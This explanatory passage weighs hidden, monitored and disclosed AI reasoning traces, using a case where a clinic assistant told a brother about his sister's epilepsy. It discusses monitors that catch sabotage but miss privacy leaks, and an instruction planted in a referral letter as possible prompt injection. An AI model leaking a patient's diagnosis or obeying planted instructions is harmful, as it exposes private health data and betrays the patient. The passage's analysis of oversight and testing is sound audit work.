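OpenAI hides reasoning traces from the public but monitors them itself. It checks the full record of its models' internal work, including the reasoning, and has added monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever Astra uses tools for customers. In theory, keeping traces hidden means nobody has to train them to be presentable. OpenAI also thinks secrecy makes dangerous skills harder to copy. Panfilov and colleagues partly agree, since they see a benefit in letting a model think about harmful information without passing it on.

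The argument that hiding traces keeps training from shaping them has weakened, because OpenAI and Anthropic both exposed traces to grading while hiding them from customers. Providers also look for the problems that worry them most, so a monitor built to detect sabotage might not flag an assistant that tells a brother about his sister's epilepsy.

Panfilov and colleagues think that, from a safety perspective alone, letting users read the full reasoning would be better. A provider's many customers would look for different problems, including ones a small group of safety researchers wouldn't think of. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that providers consider eventually turning off encryption for older models, whose reasoning is presumably less useful to competitors.

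This should apply only to new traces, because releasing the keys for old ones would let anyone read the private details in logs that people have already published. A company whose customers read its models' traces also has an incentive to train the models to produce traces that look good. Disclosing only older models' traces would reduce that incentive for the newest models, but an older model's traces may reveal little about how its successors behave.

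asimovaddendum proposes tiers of access. Business customers that use a model for critical work would get full traces, safety researchers would get enough data to test their methods, and regulators would get records of decisions that they can audit. METR's agreements are already an informal version of the researchers' tier, though the providers can end them.

The customers' tier would be the hardest to protect, because Anthropic and OpenAI have reported thousands of fraudulent accounts. Tiers also create new ways for private data to spread. Ana gave the clinic her diagnosis so that it could treat her, not so that a safety researcher could study the assistant. Researchers can often avoid using private data by working with test cases, as METR did when it gave Sol software tasks.

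Narrower access would probably work better for complaints. The clinic could send the provider the encrypted block from the brother's conversation, and the provider could check that it came from the clinic's account and decrypt only that trace. A complaint usually needs only one trace, so the provider could strictly limit requests, which would leave little for a competitor to exploit. If the provider didn't want the clinic to see the text, an independent auditor could read it and report what the assistant had considered.

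This would work only if the trace still existed and the provider still had the key. A provider that retired old keys to protect leaked logs would also make this evidence unreadable, unless it first re-encrypted the blocks that customers needed.

### Ana's complaint under each arrangement

The clinic can read the visible conversation in every case. The table shows who could also find out what the assistant wrote in its reasoning, assuming someone has kept the trace.

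| Arrangement | Ana | The clinic | The provider | An outside auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden, with internal monitoring | Learns only what the clinic or provider tells her | Can't read it, but may have a summary | Can read it | Needs the provider's agreement |
| Open to customers | Can ask the clinic for it | Can read it | Can read it | Can get it from the clinic |
| Open for older models only | As above if the assistant runs on an older model | As above if the assistant runs on an older model | Can read it | As above if the assistant runs on an older model |
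| Tiered access | Gets the findings | Can read it if the clinic qualifies | Can read it | Can read it under agreed conditions |
| One trace released after a complaint | Gets the findings | Can read that trace, or gets an auditor's report | Can read it | Can read that trace if the clinic or provider appoints one |

Ana shouldn't automatically get the whole trace even if the clinic can read it. The conversation was her brother's, and the reasoning might mention his private details or the names of patients in neighbouring slots. Usually, the clinic would have to give her an extract or an explanation.

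The trace would show what the model wrote, which may not be what caused its answer. A line such as "he is her brother, so he probably knows" would be evidence that the assistant made an assumption. A reference to an instruction in the referral letter would point to prompt injection. If the trace mentions neither, either could still be the cause.

The clinic can get better evidence by changing one thing at a time, much as Guan and colleagues do in some of their tests. Suppose the developer runs the brother's conversation 50 times with the referral letter in the context and 50 times without it. If the assistant reveals the diagnosis in 30 of the runs with the letter and none of the runs without it, the letter is almost certainly the cause. If it reveals the diagnosis equally often with and without the letter, the developer can next test whether it stops when the system prompt states that relatives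 may not know.

These tests need no access to the reasoning, so the clinic could run them on any hosted model. They show how the assistant tends to behave, but not what it considered that day. The results may also differ if the provider has changed the model since then. The developer should replace Ana's record with an invented patient's so that the tests don't send her diagnosis to the provider again with every run.
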